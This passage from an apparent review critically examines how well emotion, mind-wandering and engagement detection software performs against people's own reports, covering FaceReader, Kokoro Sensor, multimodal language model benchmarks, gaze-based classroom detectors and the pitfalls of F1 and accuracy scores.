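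Part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the software misses slight facial movements. In one experiment that Shepelenko and colleagues describe, people first made joyful, angry and neutral faces deliberately, and both FaceReader and electrodes on the facial muscles could distinguish them. When people just watched the material, the electrodes still detected changes in the muscles but FaceReader did not. Better cameras and models could recover some of the lost accuracy, but they cannot help when the face does not react at all.

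### FaceReader and the pictures of dogs

Shepelenko and colleagues also ran their own test of FaceReader version 8. They showed 88 volunteers 32 pictures of dogs, some visibly ill, and asked them after each picture how much money they would donate. The volunteers then saw the pictures again and rated their feelings. FaceReader's score for valence (how negative or positive an emotion is) correlated with the volunteers' ratings at .46 in one group and .87 in the other.

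The groups differed mainly in how much of the face the camera could see. The 43 people in the first group wore electrodes attached with skin-colored tape, which covered 10 to 12 square centimeters above the eyebrow and on the cheek. The 45 people in the second group had bare faces. The two groups' ratings and donations were nearly the same, so a difference in feeling is unlikely to explain the gap. The tape may not explain all of it, since the first group also included four people with glasses and two with short beards, and the software analyzed half as many video frames per second for that group. Still, the result suggests that covering a small part of the face can make the software much less accurate.

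A correlation of .87 seems to contradict the laboratory studies, where the link between feeling and face was about .30. The explanation is averaging. For each picture, the researchers averaged FaceReader's scores over the whole group, did the same with the ratings, and then correlated the 32 pairs of averages. Suppose that the picture accounts for a share *a* of the variation in single face scores and a share *b* of the variation in single ratings, that it pushes both in the same direction, and that the rest is unrelated noise. Then

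*correlation between single readings* = √(*ab*)

*correlation between averages over n people* = √( *na*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*a*) × *nb*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*b*) )

If 10 percent of the variance in face readings and 40 percent of the variance in ratings is common to everyone tested (invented but plausible figures), one person's face readings and ratings correlate at only .20. Averages over 45 people correlate at .90.

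The .87 therefore shows that FaceReader can rank pictures by how unpleasant a group of people finds them, but not that it could identify one upset viewer among 45.

Other results from the same test were weaker. FaceReader's score for arousal, meaning how calm or excited a person is, did not correlate significantly with self-reports in either group, even after averaging. In the bare-faced group, the correlations were .87 for happiness, .60 for anger and .55 for sadness, but those for fear, disgust and surprise were not significant. The valence result also depended on subtracting each person's score in the second before the picture appeared. Without that correction, the correlation fell from .87 to .71. Experimenters can make the correction because they know when the picture will appear, but a meeting or lesson has no equivalent neutral second.

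### Making a face on request

Kokoro Sensor, a Japanese product already in clinical use, labels faces as positive, neutral or negative. Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi (2026), in *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, asked 40 healthy young adults to hold a neutral, a happy and a negative expression for 30 seconds each. They compared the software's most frequent label in each half-minute with the expression they had asked for, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

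*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The software's kappa was .83 for telling positive from neutral faces and .15 for telling negative from neutral ones. With both kinds of face equally common, a kappa of .15 means the software called negative faces negative only about 15 percentage points more often than it called neutral faces negative. The uncertainty range for that figure includes zero.

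When the participants saw the results afterwards, they agreed in 85 percent of the negative cases that the software had matched what they meant to express, while the researcher agreed in 70 percent. People seem to readily accept a label once they have seen it, so a vendor's survey of whether users find the readings accurate would be a lenient test.

The experiment tested whether the software detects obvious expressions under good conditions, and it mostly missed the negative ones. Subtle expressions should be harder still. The experiment cannot show whether the software detects feelings, because it scored the software against the expressions participants were told to make. The researchers had screened out anyone in a markedly bad mood, so the people making negative faces presumably felt fine, and software that read their feelings correctly would have failed the test.

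### Multimodal language models

Many researchers have moved from specialized classifiers to multimodal large language models, which accept pictures, video or sound along with text. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 photographs from the test sets of four widely used collections. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 62 percent, compared with 13 or 14 percent for guessing. Most of the models recognized happy faces more than 80 percent of the time and almost never recognized contempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only 23 percent, largely because it labeled blurry faces neutral. Larger models were not consistently better. The small version of InternVL3 scored 61 percent, while the largest, nearly ten times its size, scored 58 percent.

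The most recent scores come from Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, who used 2,000 video segments from social media and existing datasets, with seven possible emotions. They tested what happens when some of the information is missing, for instance because the face is blurred or the sound has failed. These are the accuracies, in percent, for five of the seven models:

| Model | Everything intact | Facial detail missing | Picture missing | Facial detail and sound missing |
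|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51 | 49 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 48 | 45 | 43 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46 | 51 | 44 | 38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 27 | 25 | 50 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 23 | 26 | 44 | 21 |

The best model was right about half the time with picture and sound intact. The test included no flagship model from OpenAI or Google, so stronger systems may well do better. For the top three models, removing facial detail made little difference as long as the sound remained, but removing both lowered accuracy by 8 to 13 points. The two small OpenAI models were about twice as accurate without any picture as with picture and sound intact. The test conditions appear to use different clips, so small differences between them mean little, but these two models' gap of more than 20 points suggests that the pictures caused errors.

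*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models could identify the emotions a video evokes in its viewers, which is a different skill from reading the emotions of a person on camera. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 58 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55 percent, compared with 40 percent for guessing.

GPT-5.4 had also helped to draft that benchmark's emotion labels, which people then checked. AI models led the labeling for four of the 12 evaluation benchmarks that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, and assisted with three more. If a model scores well on labels that a similar model proposed, part of the score may reflect tendencies the two models share. Even so, Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that multimodal models without special training do worse on emotion than on other multimodal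 tasks.

Researchers' definitions of the task have become more modest. The same survey describes facial expression recognition as inferring "human emotional states". *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey by some of the same researchers, defines the goal as identifying "observable facial expressions" and the emotional qualities associated with them. It refers to the state a person actually experiences only when defining recognition from bodily signals. A product that displays "stressed" beside an employee's name claims more than the later definition of facial expression recognition supports.

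### Tests against the person's own account

In a few tests, the reference labels come from the person who had the emotion. Most of these tests use text, which employers can also scan for sentiment. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) collected almost 34,000 Reddit passages in which people named their own emotion, typically after the words "I feel". They hid the emotion word and had 14 language models fill in the blank. This benchmark, EXPRESS, accepts 251 emotion words as answers.

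The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, found the exact word 36 percent of the time after seeing four similar examples. This is a harsh standard, since "grateful" counts as wrong when the author wrote "thankful", so the researchers also broke each word down into eight basic emotions and a positive or negative tone. GPT-4o matched the whole profile 44 percent of the time. Without examples, it was no better at finding the exact word than RoBERTa, a far smaller and older model designed to fill gaps in text. Models newer than GPT-4o may well do better.

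Shu and colleagues took 213 passages where GPT-4o's word and the author's word had different profiles. Three experts on emotion chose the word that fit better, without knowing which was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word 97 times and the author's 89 times. Some authors probably did choose their words carelessly, but the vote does not show that the model's words were more accurate. The experts had only the text to go on, and even they could not reliably tell whether a word that suited a passage better than the author's own also described how the author felt.

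In the social media study, Bagdon and colleagues trained models on labels from the people who wrote the posts instead of labels from readers. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.51, slightly above the 0.48 of the readers' majority vote. So a model can learn something about the writers that readers miss. The posts also contained pictures, but replacing each picture with a random one barely changed the result.

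The model's score rose to 0.60 when it received the author's private description of the event behind the post, with the name of the emotion removed. On the 10 percent of posts where the main emotion differed from the one the author had felt during the event, the model's score fell by 0.21 and the readers' score fell by 0.25. A company would most want to identify the writer's feelings in cases like these, such as when a furious customer writes politely.

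The most favorable results come from speech. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how much each passage mattered personally to the speaker. In the monologues, a model reading the transcript agreed with the speakers' own ratings of valence (how positive or negative they felt) at 0.8 where the subject mattered most and close to zero where it mattered least. In the acted conversations, the figures were 0.7 and about 0.25. No method helped much with judging how calm or excited people felt in the monologues.

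Eye tracking shows a similar gap between perceived and felt emotion. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) recorded people's gaze while they watched actors express emotions. Its model reached an F1 score of 0.77 when predicting whether viewers thought the actor's emotion was positive or negative, but did less well at predicting what the viewers themselves felt. The model's inputs also included the emotion the actor was trying to express, which was an obvious shortcut for predicting what viewers perceived.

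### Whether context answers the older criticism

Barrett and other critics object that a face means little without its context. Defenders of the new models can reply that these systems also process context, including posture, tone of voice, the room and the conversation. For example, a model that also detects a stadium scoreboard need not classify a scream as terror.

Extra information can help a system get from the features it detects to a label. Sound made up for blurred faces in tests by Jia and colleagues. Descriptions of events improved the predictions of Bagdon and colleagues' model. Newer models may also get better at detecting faint movements. But if someone sits still and shows no sign of what they feel, the model has to base its prediction on how people usually feel in that situation.

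Suppose a company announces layoffs in a video call and the software labels every motionless face "anxious". The label may be right for most of the staff, but the same guess could be made from the announcement alone, without seeing anyone's face. It will be wrong for a woman who has been hoping for a severance payment, and nothing in the picture could have corrected it.

Context is also least useful when schools and employers want to compare people. Thirty students in one lesson share the same room, teacher and topic, so none of these can explain why one student is bored and another is not. Benchmarks mix many scenes, and the scene alone can reveal much about the emotion. Any accuracy gained from context on a benchmark may therefore shrink or disappear in a classroom. A better test would put many people in the same situation, ask each what they felt, and check whether the software could detect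 the differences. Shepelenko and colleagues had nearly the right data for this, because everyone looked at the same 32 pictures, but they analyzed only the averages for each picture.

What people write or say varies from person to person even within one lesson or meeting, which probably explains why the best agreement with self-reports came from transcripts of people talking about things that mattered to them. Emotion recognition could therefore work better in a tutoring program that talks with a student than with a camera at the front of the room. It would still depend on what the student chose to reveal, and a student who writes "fine" to every question reveals very little.

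## Tests of attention detection against people's own reports

Attention looks easier to detect than emotion, because people have to look at a page to read it. The main difficulty is mind wandering, because people often keep looking at the task while thinking about something else. Researchers therefore test attention detectors mostly by asking people whether they were thinking about the task. In these tests, detectors usually do better than random guessing, but by less than the published scores suggest.

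### What eye movements can and cannot show

People take in visual detail mainly during fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot. During saccades, the quick jumps between fixations, the visual system suppresses most input. A reader has to keep moving her gaze to new words, so a student who stares out of the window for five minutes is not reading. A student following a diagram has to look at the part under discussion. Gaze is therefore a plausible sign of attention during visual tasks.

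A student who looks at the page may not be reading it. In *Automated Gaze-Based Mind Wandering Detection during Computerized Learning in Classrooms*, Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2019) describe mind wandering as a state in which the eyes rest on the right spot but the person processes very little. They cite studies in which people whose minds wandered made fewer and longer fixations and blinked more, and a detector has to pick up changes like these.

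The changes in gaze are small. Of the general gaze measures that Hutt and colleagues compared, the number of fixations differed most between wandering and attentive moments, by 0.41 standard deviations. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen wandering moment has fewer fixations than a randomly chosen attentive one about 61 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

The signs also differ between studies. Some experiments found that readers looked longer at each word when their minds wandered, some found the opposite, and others found no difference (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025, *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*). Measures averaged over a whole passage seem more useful than word-by-word ones. A model can combine dozens of weak signs, but it may learn patterns that hold only for one task or group of people.

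### Asking people where their minds were

Researchers using thought probes interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask whether they were on task just before. In a study by Hutt and colleagues, students heard a beep every 90 to 120 seconds and pressed one key if they had been paying attention, another if they had deliberately thought about something else, and a third if their thoughts had drifted. The alternative is self-caught reports, in which people press a key whenever they notice their minds have wandered. These reports miss every episode the person fails to notice. Probes can catch those episodes, but each probe also brings the person's attention back to the task.

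There is decent evidence that probes measure something real. Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, point out that people report more mind wandering in easy tasks than in hard ones and make more errors just before they report it. The reports also correlate with changes in pupil size and brain activity, which people cannot observe in themselves. Kane and colleagues add that the usual objection to self-reports applies mainly to people's explanations of their behavior, which are less reliable than their reports of what they were just thinking about.

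Self-reports of mind wandering have weaknesses, though. In two of three experiments that Kane and colleagues review, people who received more probes reported less mind wandering. In one of those two, people also reported more of it right after making an obvious mistake, so some may have inferred from the mistake that they had not been paying attention. Students may also not want to admit that their minds wandered. Finally, researchers have assessed mind wandering in nearly 70 ways, which makes results hard to compare.

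No objective marker can yet replace people's own reports. *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings* (Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues, 2026) states that no behavioral or brain measure identifies mind wandering with certainty. Pupil size, for example, changes with light as well as with thought. Even a better marker would have to be checked against people's reports. The tests therefore cannot show that a detector has correctly caught a lapse the student did not notice or would not admit, and instead count it as a false alarm.

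### Five studies in high-school biology classes

Hutt and colleagues' five studies are a standard reference because they took mind wandering detection out of the laboratory. In the first, 135 high-school students learned biology from GuruTutor, a program that teaches through conversation with an animated tutor. Each student used a laptop with a $99 eye tracker, which they set up by following on-screen instructions. The researchers obtained gaze data in 85 percent of sessions. Faulty drivers, automatic updates and failed calibrations prevented them from collecting it in the others.

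In the second study, the researchers trained a detector on some of these students and tested it on others, using gaze data from the 30 seconds before each probe. Students reported mind wandering in 23 percent of the 2,334 probes with enough data. The detector reached an F1 score of .59, compared with .24 for alarms raised at random.

The F1 of .59 does not fit the other figures in the article, which reports that the detector flagged 65 percent of the wandering moments and 52 percent of the attentive ones. If 23 of every 100 moments are wandering, that makes about 15 correct flags and 40 false ones, and an F1 of about .38. The F1 would be near .59 only if about half of the test moments were wandering, but Hutt and colleagues say they kept the original proportions in the test sets. A later analysis in the article, limited to moments with both gaze and face data, gives an F1 of .45 for the same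 kind of detector, which does fit the figures reported with it.

The third study tested whether detectors transfer between settings, using data from 153 undergraduates who had worked with GuruTutor one at a time in a laboratory. A detector trained in the laboratory scored .44 there and .43 in the classroom, but one trained in the classroom scored only .33 in the laboratory. Hutt and colleagues conclude that laboratory detectors transfer to classrooms but classroom detectors do not transfer to the laboratory.

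Part of this difference probably comes from how readily each detector flagged mind wandering. In the classroom, the laboratory-trained detector flagged 82 percent of wandering moments and 65 percent of attentive ones, a gap of 17 points. In the laboratory, the classroom-trained detector flagged 39 percent and 28 percent, a gap of 11 points. Both could tell the two kinds of moment apart a little, but the one that flagged more got the higher F1 score. Hutt and colleagues report that the difference remained when they changed the threshold for flagging, so the flagging rate cannot explain all of it.

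In the fourth study, two detectors that used gaze scored .45 and .49, while two that used facial movements scored .31 and .30. Combining gaze and face detectors helped slightly when one kind of data was missing, which happens often in a classroom, but did not help when both were available.

In the fifth study, the detector ran live with 39 new students. It triggered 351 probes, and another 350 came at random times. The F1 score was .40, down from .59 offline. Hutt and colleagues attribute much of the drop to missing data, because the live system counted an episode as missed if it had no usable gaze data during it. That may be partly right, but if the true offline score was closer to .38 or .45, the live score was little or no lower.

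The published figures from the live test imply that students were mind wandering at roughly 30 percent of the probes the detector triggered and a little under 25 percent of the random ones. An alarm therefore gave the tutor only a little information about a student's attention.

Hutt and colleagues also checked whether the detector predicted learning. In the live test, students scored slightly lower after sessions with more detected mind wandering (a correlation of −.20). The correlation between students' own reports of mind wandering and their scores was only −.04. The researchers count the first figure as evidence for the detector. But if the detector predicted learning because it measured mind wandering, the students' reports ought to have predicted learning too. The detector may have picked up something else about students who were struggling, and in a sample this small both correlations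 could be due to chance.

### What an F1 score of .40 means

Suppose a detector judges 100 moments, of which 24 are mind wandering. It raises 26 alarms, and 10 of them are right. That leaves 16 false alarms and 14 missed episodes. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 10/26, or 38 percent. Recall, the share of episodes found, is 10/24, or 42 percent. F1 combines them:

*F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all real episodes)* = 20 / (26 + 24) = .40

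The same 100 moments can be used to score some strategies that need no detector at all:

| Strategy | Alarms | Correct alarms | F1 | Moments judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 26 | 10 | .40 | 70% |
| Random alarms at 24 moments | 24 | about 6 | .24 | about 64% |
| An alarm at every moment | 100 | 24 | .39 | 24% |
| No alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76% |

The .24 that researchers often call chance is the score for flagging moments at random, about as often as minds actually wander. Flagging every moment takes no more skill but scores .39. The general formula for flagging every moment is 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the base rate, the share of judged moments in which the state occurs.

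In Hutt and colleagues' live test, the base rate was 27 percent, not 24. Flagging every probed moment would have given an F1 of about .43, slightly above the detector's .40. The detector still has some value, because a tutor that interrupted students constantly would be unbearable, and 32 percent of the detector's alarms were right, compared with 27 percent expected by chance. But comparing its F1 of .40 with a chance level of .24 makes that advantage look much larger than it was.

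F1 also doesn't count the attentive moments that a detector correctly leaves alone. If the 24 episodes were spread over 1,000 moments instead of 100, the same 10 correct alarms and 16 false ones would still give .40, even though the episodes would be much harder to find. Flagging every moment would then score only about .05. So an F1 score means little without the base rate, precision and recall. The false alarm rate also matters, as does the number of moments the researchers dropped for lack of data (386 of 2,720 probes in the offline study).

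In a 50-minute lesson, a detector that checks 30 students every half minute makes 3,000 judgments. If minds wander 23 percent of the time, the offline detector, at its published rates, would give a teacher about 450 correct alarms and 1,200 false ones. The share of false alarms would vary between students, whose own reported rates of mind wandering in a session ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and every alarm would be false for a student whose mind never wandered.

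### Fourteen datasets and people the model has not seen

Bodonhelyi and colleagues provide the broadest recent evidence. They reviewed research on mind wandering detection in education, then ran 13 kinds of model, from simple statistical ones to neural networks, on 14 datasets. Some datasets used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Others used eye tracking or facial video, and one combined several sensors. They tested each model only on people whose data they had not used to train it.

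Besides F1, they report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen wandering moment a higher score than a randomly chosen attentive one. Guessing gives .50 whatever the base rate, so the AUC is easier to compare across datasets than F1. The table shows the model with the best F1 on each dataset.

| Sensor | Datasets | Best F1 | AUC of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | 7 | .54 to .64, and one .86 | .50 to .63, and one .89 |
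| Eye tracking | 5 | .51 to .66 | .48 to .68 |
| Facial video | 3 | .43 to .61 | .33 to .60 |
| Heart and skin signals | 1 | .56 | .65 |
| Face, gaze, heart and skin together | 1 | .47 | .44 |

The F1 scores are higher than those of Hutt and colleagues, but students' minds wandered more often in most of these datasets, up to 53 percent of the time, and F1 tends to rise with that rate. In about half of the 17 comparisons, the best model's F1 was no better than the score from labeling every moment as mind wandering. Most of the AUCs are slightly above chance. Even these results overstate performance, because they come from the best of 13 models.

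Two of the results look unreliable. The EEG result of .89 comes from a dataset of 12 people, so the model was tested on only one or two of them. The .33 for facial video would mean that the model ranked moments worse than chance. That is inconsistent with the same model's other scores, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

Attention models perform much worse on people they were not trained on. In one EEG dataset, 14 people watched a teaching video. The original researchers tested their model on people whose data had also been used to train it, and reported an AUC of .88. The best AUC on new people was .59. A model trained on someone's data can learn what that person's signals normally look like. A school that installs a finished product would get a result closer to .59, unless every student first answered enough probes to train a personal version.

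Detecting attention is also difficult at home. In the four datasets collected there with ordinary webcams, the best models' AUCs ranged from .48 to .62. EEG, which measures brain activity directly, showed no consistent advantage in the benchmark, and few families would put electrodes on a child for homework. An earlier review of 42 studies, *Detecting When the Mind Wanders Off Task in Real-time* (2023), found that gaze data usually worked better than data from other sensors and that combining sensors gave no clear advantage.

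Bodonhelyi and colleagues got better scores when they used data from just after a report of mind wandering instead of just before it. On their own eye-tracking data, F1 rose from .66 to .77. They suggest that the model detects students re-engaging with the material, for instance by catching up on what they missed. But the wandering examples now came from just after an interruption or a key press, and the attentive examples did not, so the model may partly have learned to recognize students who had just been interrupted or pressed a key.

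### Aware and unaware mind wandering

A student who decides to plan her weekend during a lecture differs from one who drifts off without noticing, but most detectors treat both kinds of mind wandering as a single state. Bühler (2024), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated Assessment of Attention-Related Processes during Learning*, describes a study that separates the two. Eighty-seven university students watched a 60-minute statistics lecture, during which they were asked 15 times what they had been thinking about and, if it was unrelated to the lecture, whether they had been aware of it.

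In this group, students were off task at 41 percent of the probes during the lecture, and aware of it in 63 percent of those cases. They made fewer fixations when they were off task without realizing it than when they were on task, but when they knew they were off task, their gaze did not differ significantly from that of attentive students.

Bühler, Bozkir and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Aware and Unaware Mind Wandering During Lecture Viewing*, combined eye tracking, facial video and a wristband to detect aware and unaware mind wandering in the same students. They report results as a percentage above chance, where 0 percent is chance level and 100 percent is perfect performance. The scores were 20 percent for aware mind wandering, 14 percent for unaware, and 40 percent when the two counted as one state.

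Mind wandering that students don't notice is the hardest kind to detect and may also do the most harm. Students who were mostly unaware of their mind wandering did worse than attentive students on both factual and inference questions, while those who were mostly aware did worse mainly on the inference questions. A tutor would probably want to treat the two groups differently, because reminding a student that she has drifted off could help if she had not noticed, but is unlikely to help if she is bored and has chosen to think about something else.

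Bühler and colleagues found that three sensors together worked better than any one alone. Bodonhelyi and colleagues, using data from the same study, found that the combination did worse than each sensor alone. Its F1 score was .47, compared with .61 for facial video, .56 for heart and skin signals and .55 for gaze. Bühler and colleagues had tested on each student in turn, while Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested on one fixed group of about seven people. With so few people, the ranking of sensors can easily change depending on who is in the group.

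The probes also show that "on task" is hard to define. At 16 percent of them, students were thinking about whether they understood the lecture, and at another 8 percent they were developing an idea from it. A student doing either might miss the next sentence and still be learning. Whether a detector should flag that student depends on how the teacher defines attention.

### Closed eyes, drowsiness and glances off the road

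Driver monitoring is often easier to test because the software is meant to detect something visible, such as closed eyes, rather than a hidden state. Two people can watch a recording, mark the frames in which the driver's eyelids are shut, and compare their marks with each other and then with the software's output. To test gaze direction, researchers can ask drivers to look at the mirror, the radio and the road in turn and check whether the system identifies each one correctly.

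Drowsiness is harder to measure because it is partly an inner state, but researchers can measure several signs of it independently. One common measure is the share of time the eyelids are at least 80 percent closed. To test it, researchers can keep volunteers awake overnight, record brain activity that indicates approaching sleep, and count slow or missed responses in a reaction test. If the eyelid measure rises with the other two, that is good evidence that it reflects drowsiness. None of these measures relies on the driver's own opinion, which may be mistaken. They are still imperfect, since a driver may squint because the sun is low or be dangerously tired with her eyes open.

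Even when a system detects something visible, such as closed eyes, most of its alarms can be false if the event is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver's eyes stay closed for too long in 10 of every 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving, and that a camera system catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 110 alarms, of which only about 10 would be right. But the developers could watch the 110 clips, notice, for example, that many of the false alarms involved sunglasses, and correct the software. With mind wandering, watching the clip does not show whether the alarm was right.

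An alarm's label should match what the test checked. If a camera detects glances accurately, "eyes off the road" is a fair label, but "inattentive" goes beyond what was tested. A driver who looks over her shoulder before changing lanes takes her eyes off the road ahead to drive safely. In research that Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite, drivers reported mind wandering during about 40 percent of their driving time, and many of them were presumably looking straight ahead.

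## Tests of engagement detection against observers, self-reports and learning

Engagement includes interest and mental effort as well as behavior, so before training a detector, researchers must decide which of these count and whose judgment to trust. The resulting detectors reproduce observers' impressions moderately well. But observers and students often disagree, and there is little evidence that the detectors track learning.

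### How engagement becomes a label

Most researchers show people recordings of students and ask them to rate how engaged the students look. *The Faces of Engagement* (Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, 2014) describes a typical procedure. University students rated engagement on a scale from 1 (looking away from the task, or eyes closed) to 4 (so engaged that the student deserves praise). The researchers told them to judge how engaged a student appeared and not to guess what was going on in the student's mind. A glance at another person, or a blink caught in a single frame, therefore counted as level 1.

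Agreement between annotators depended on how much they saw at once. Cohen's kappa was .39 for one-minute clips, .68 for ten-second clips and .56 for single frames. A student can look bored at the start of a minute and absorbed at the end, so annotators didn't know which single rating to give a one-minute clip.

Other researchers send observers into the classroom. The best-known method is the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol, or BROMP. An observer takes the students in a fixed order, watches each one with side glances for up to 20 seconds, and records the first emotional state she sees and whether the student is on task. Before collecting data, trainees must reach an agreement score (kappa) of about .6 with a certified observer. Observers can use speech, posture and what is happening on the student's screen, so their labels contain information that a webcam doesn't capture. In another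 method, the Human Expert Labeling Process, trained experts watch recordings of the student and the screen and can revise their decisions.

Students can also report their own engagement, in a questionnaire after class or in response to short prompts during it. Whitehill and colleagues note that some students think it is cool to say they were not engaged, while others are embarrassed to admit it.

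### Thirty datasets with conflicting definitions

Khan, Abedi and Colella (2022), in *Inconsistencies in the Definition and Annotation of Student Engagement*, reviewed 30 datasets built to train engagement detectors for online and computer-based learning. Some annotators rated single video frames and others rated half an hour at a time. The scales ran from two categories to six levels, and a few were continuous. Some datasets covered only emotion and others only whether the student was on task, while in one, a student counted as engaged whenever her mind was not wandering. Most came with no statement of which part of engagement the labels measured, and very few used a scale that psychologists had validated.

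These differences can reverse a label. If a student turns to her neighbor to discuss the problem on her screen, a BROMP observer records "on-task conversation", but the rule that Whitehill and colleagues used puts her at level 1, not engaged at all. Such conversations made up 21 percent of the behavior that observers recorded in one school computer lab. A detector trained on the stricter rule could match its own labels and still disagree with observers about much of the time in that lab, without any technical fault.

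For DAiSEE, one of the few public datasets, ten untrained crowdworkers rated engagement in ten-second clips on four levels, from very low to very high. Khan and colleagues cite several research groups that have since criticized these labels. Wrong labels penalize correct answers and reward models that have learned the crowdworkers' rating habits, so a higher score on DAiSEE is weak evidence of a better engagement detector.

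Disengaged moments are also rare in almost all of these datasets, which makes plain accuracy misleading.

### Why 64 percent accuracy can be worse than no detector

In *Using Video to Automatically Detect Learner Affect in Computer-Enabled Classrooms* (2016), Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues used $30 webcams to record 137 eighth- and ninth-graders playing an educational physics game in a computer lab. Up to 30 students were in the room at a time, moving around and talking. BROMP observers supplied the labels. The software used facial movements, head position and body motion, and the researchers tested it on students it had not been trained on.

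Its AUC for engagement was .68, where guessing gives .50, and it classified 64 percent of moments correctly. But students were engaged in 75 percent of the moments tested, so a program that labeled every moment "engaged" would have been 75 percent accurate. Researchers call this the majority-class baseline, and any accuracy figure should be compared with it.

The published error rates show what happens in 100 moments:

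| | Observer: engaged | Observer: not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Software: engaged | 49 | 10 |
| Software: not engaged | 26 | 15 |

The software detects 15 of the 25 moments that a teacher might want to know about, and the constant answer detects none. Kappa reflects this advantage, at about .22 for the software and 0 for the constant answer. But 26 of the software's 41 warnings are false. For boredom, which occurred in 4 percent of moments, about 6 warnings in 100 would be correct.

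The software did best on states that people can see easily, with an AUC of .87 for delight and .82 for being off task. Delighted students moved a lot and raised their cheeks. Engaged students had fairly neutral faces, and the facial feature that best distinguished them differed by only 0.16 standard deviations. An engagement detector may therefore have little evidence to use except the absence of signs of other states.

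Bosch and colleagues also had to discard about a third of the moments because the software could not find a face when students turned away, moved quickly or covered their mouths. Excited or distracted students move more, so the discarded moments were probably not typical, and the results may not hold for them.

### The case from 2014

Whitehill and colleagues had more favorable conditions, and their results are probably the strongest early evidence that software can read engagement from a face. They used a webcam directly behind an iPad to film 34 undergraduates training on memory and reasoning games. Before and after 35 minutes of training, the students took a three-minute test based on the card game Set, in which players look for groups of three matching or contrasting cards.

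The study's best-known figure is a kappa of .96 between observers judging low against high engagement. It covers only frames at level 1 or level 4, leaving out the two middle levels, which made up 56 percent of the frames. On all four levels, kappa was .56. The researchers had also removed frames on which annotators differed by more than one level, over a quarter of the total, and they say they used the same selection when measuring human agreement. That rule excludes any frame that one person put at level 1 and another at level 4, so part of the .96 probably comes from the selection.

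The software matched the human annotators at distinguishing one engagement level from the other three, with an average AUC of .73 compared with their .70. It did worse over the whole scale, where its estimates had a correlation of .50 with the average rating, compared with .71 for an individual annotator's ratings.

The study then compared engagement with test scores for 21 of the students. The share of a student's frames that annotators rated level 4 predicted her post-test score about as well as her pre-test score did (correlations of .47 and .44). With 21 students, though, the plausible range for the .47 runs from about .05 to .75. The researchers had tried several measures of engagement, and the most obvious one, a student's average rating, correlated with the post-test at only .37, which could be chance.

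A larger problem is that the students who looked very engaged had already scored higher before the training, with a correlation of .57. The partial correlation estimates how closely engagement and post-test scores are related among students with the same pre-test score:

*partial r* = (.47 − .57 × .44) / √((1 − .57²)(1 − .44²)) ≈ .30

Whitehill and colleagues report .29, which is not statistically significant. A student who is good at such games may look absorbed and score well even if being absorbed did not help her learn. The trainers may also have confounded the result by treating students who looked keen differently, since they could see the students and adjust the difficulty or offer encouragement.

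The software's readings from the training session correlated at .64 with the pre-test but at only .27 with the post-test, which was again not significant. Students improved by almost three sets of cards on average, but neither the software's readings nor the annotators' ratings were significantly related to how much each student improved.

Whitehill and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that good players had less room to improve and that nearly everyone in a short laboratory session is engaged. They found a correlation of .44 after rescaling the scores to undo the first effect, but they had tried a great many rescalings and warn against relying on the result. The study supports the claim they set out to test, that software can approximate an observer's impression of a student in front of a webcam. It also gives some evidence that this impression is related to how well the student performs, but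 it does not show that either the impression or the software detects learning.

### Ordinary lessons in a German school

In *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues applied the method to secondary-school lessons. They used the rating scale from their earlier study of 52 university students in statistics seminars. Raters watched recordings of one student at a time and used a joystick to rate the student continuously from −2 (disrupting others) to +2 (behavior such as explaining the material to a classmate).

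In the seminars, the raters' scores agreed fairly well with other measures, correlating at .49 to .62 with students' own reports of interest, involvement and mental effort, and at .30 with a knowledge test at the end. Software could analyze only 30 of the students, because classmates, laptops and water bottles hid the others' faces. Its estimates from head position and gaze correlated at .61 with the raters' scores but had no relation to the knowledge test (−.03). Among those 30 students, however, the raters' scores correlated with the test at only .14, so the group was too small to show whether the software missed something the raters saw.

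At the school, the researchers recorded 128 students over six weeks and analyzed the 15 who appeared most often and most visibly, seven in grade 8 and eight in grade 12. Serious disengagement was rare, so they set the cutoffs between low, medium and high engagement at 0.35 and 0.65. A rating of 0.3 therefore counted as "low", even though it was slightly on the engaged side of the scale's midpoint.

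The best models reached an AUC of .62 in grade 8 and .72 in grade 12. Models trained on head position worked better than those trained on facial expressions, especially in the older group. One of the strongest grade-12 models recognized 10 percent of the moments of low engagement and labeled 46 percent of them as high engagement. After the researchers gave it 60 seconds of labeled data from the student being assessed, it recognized 19 percent of the low-engagement moments.

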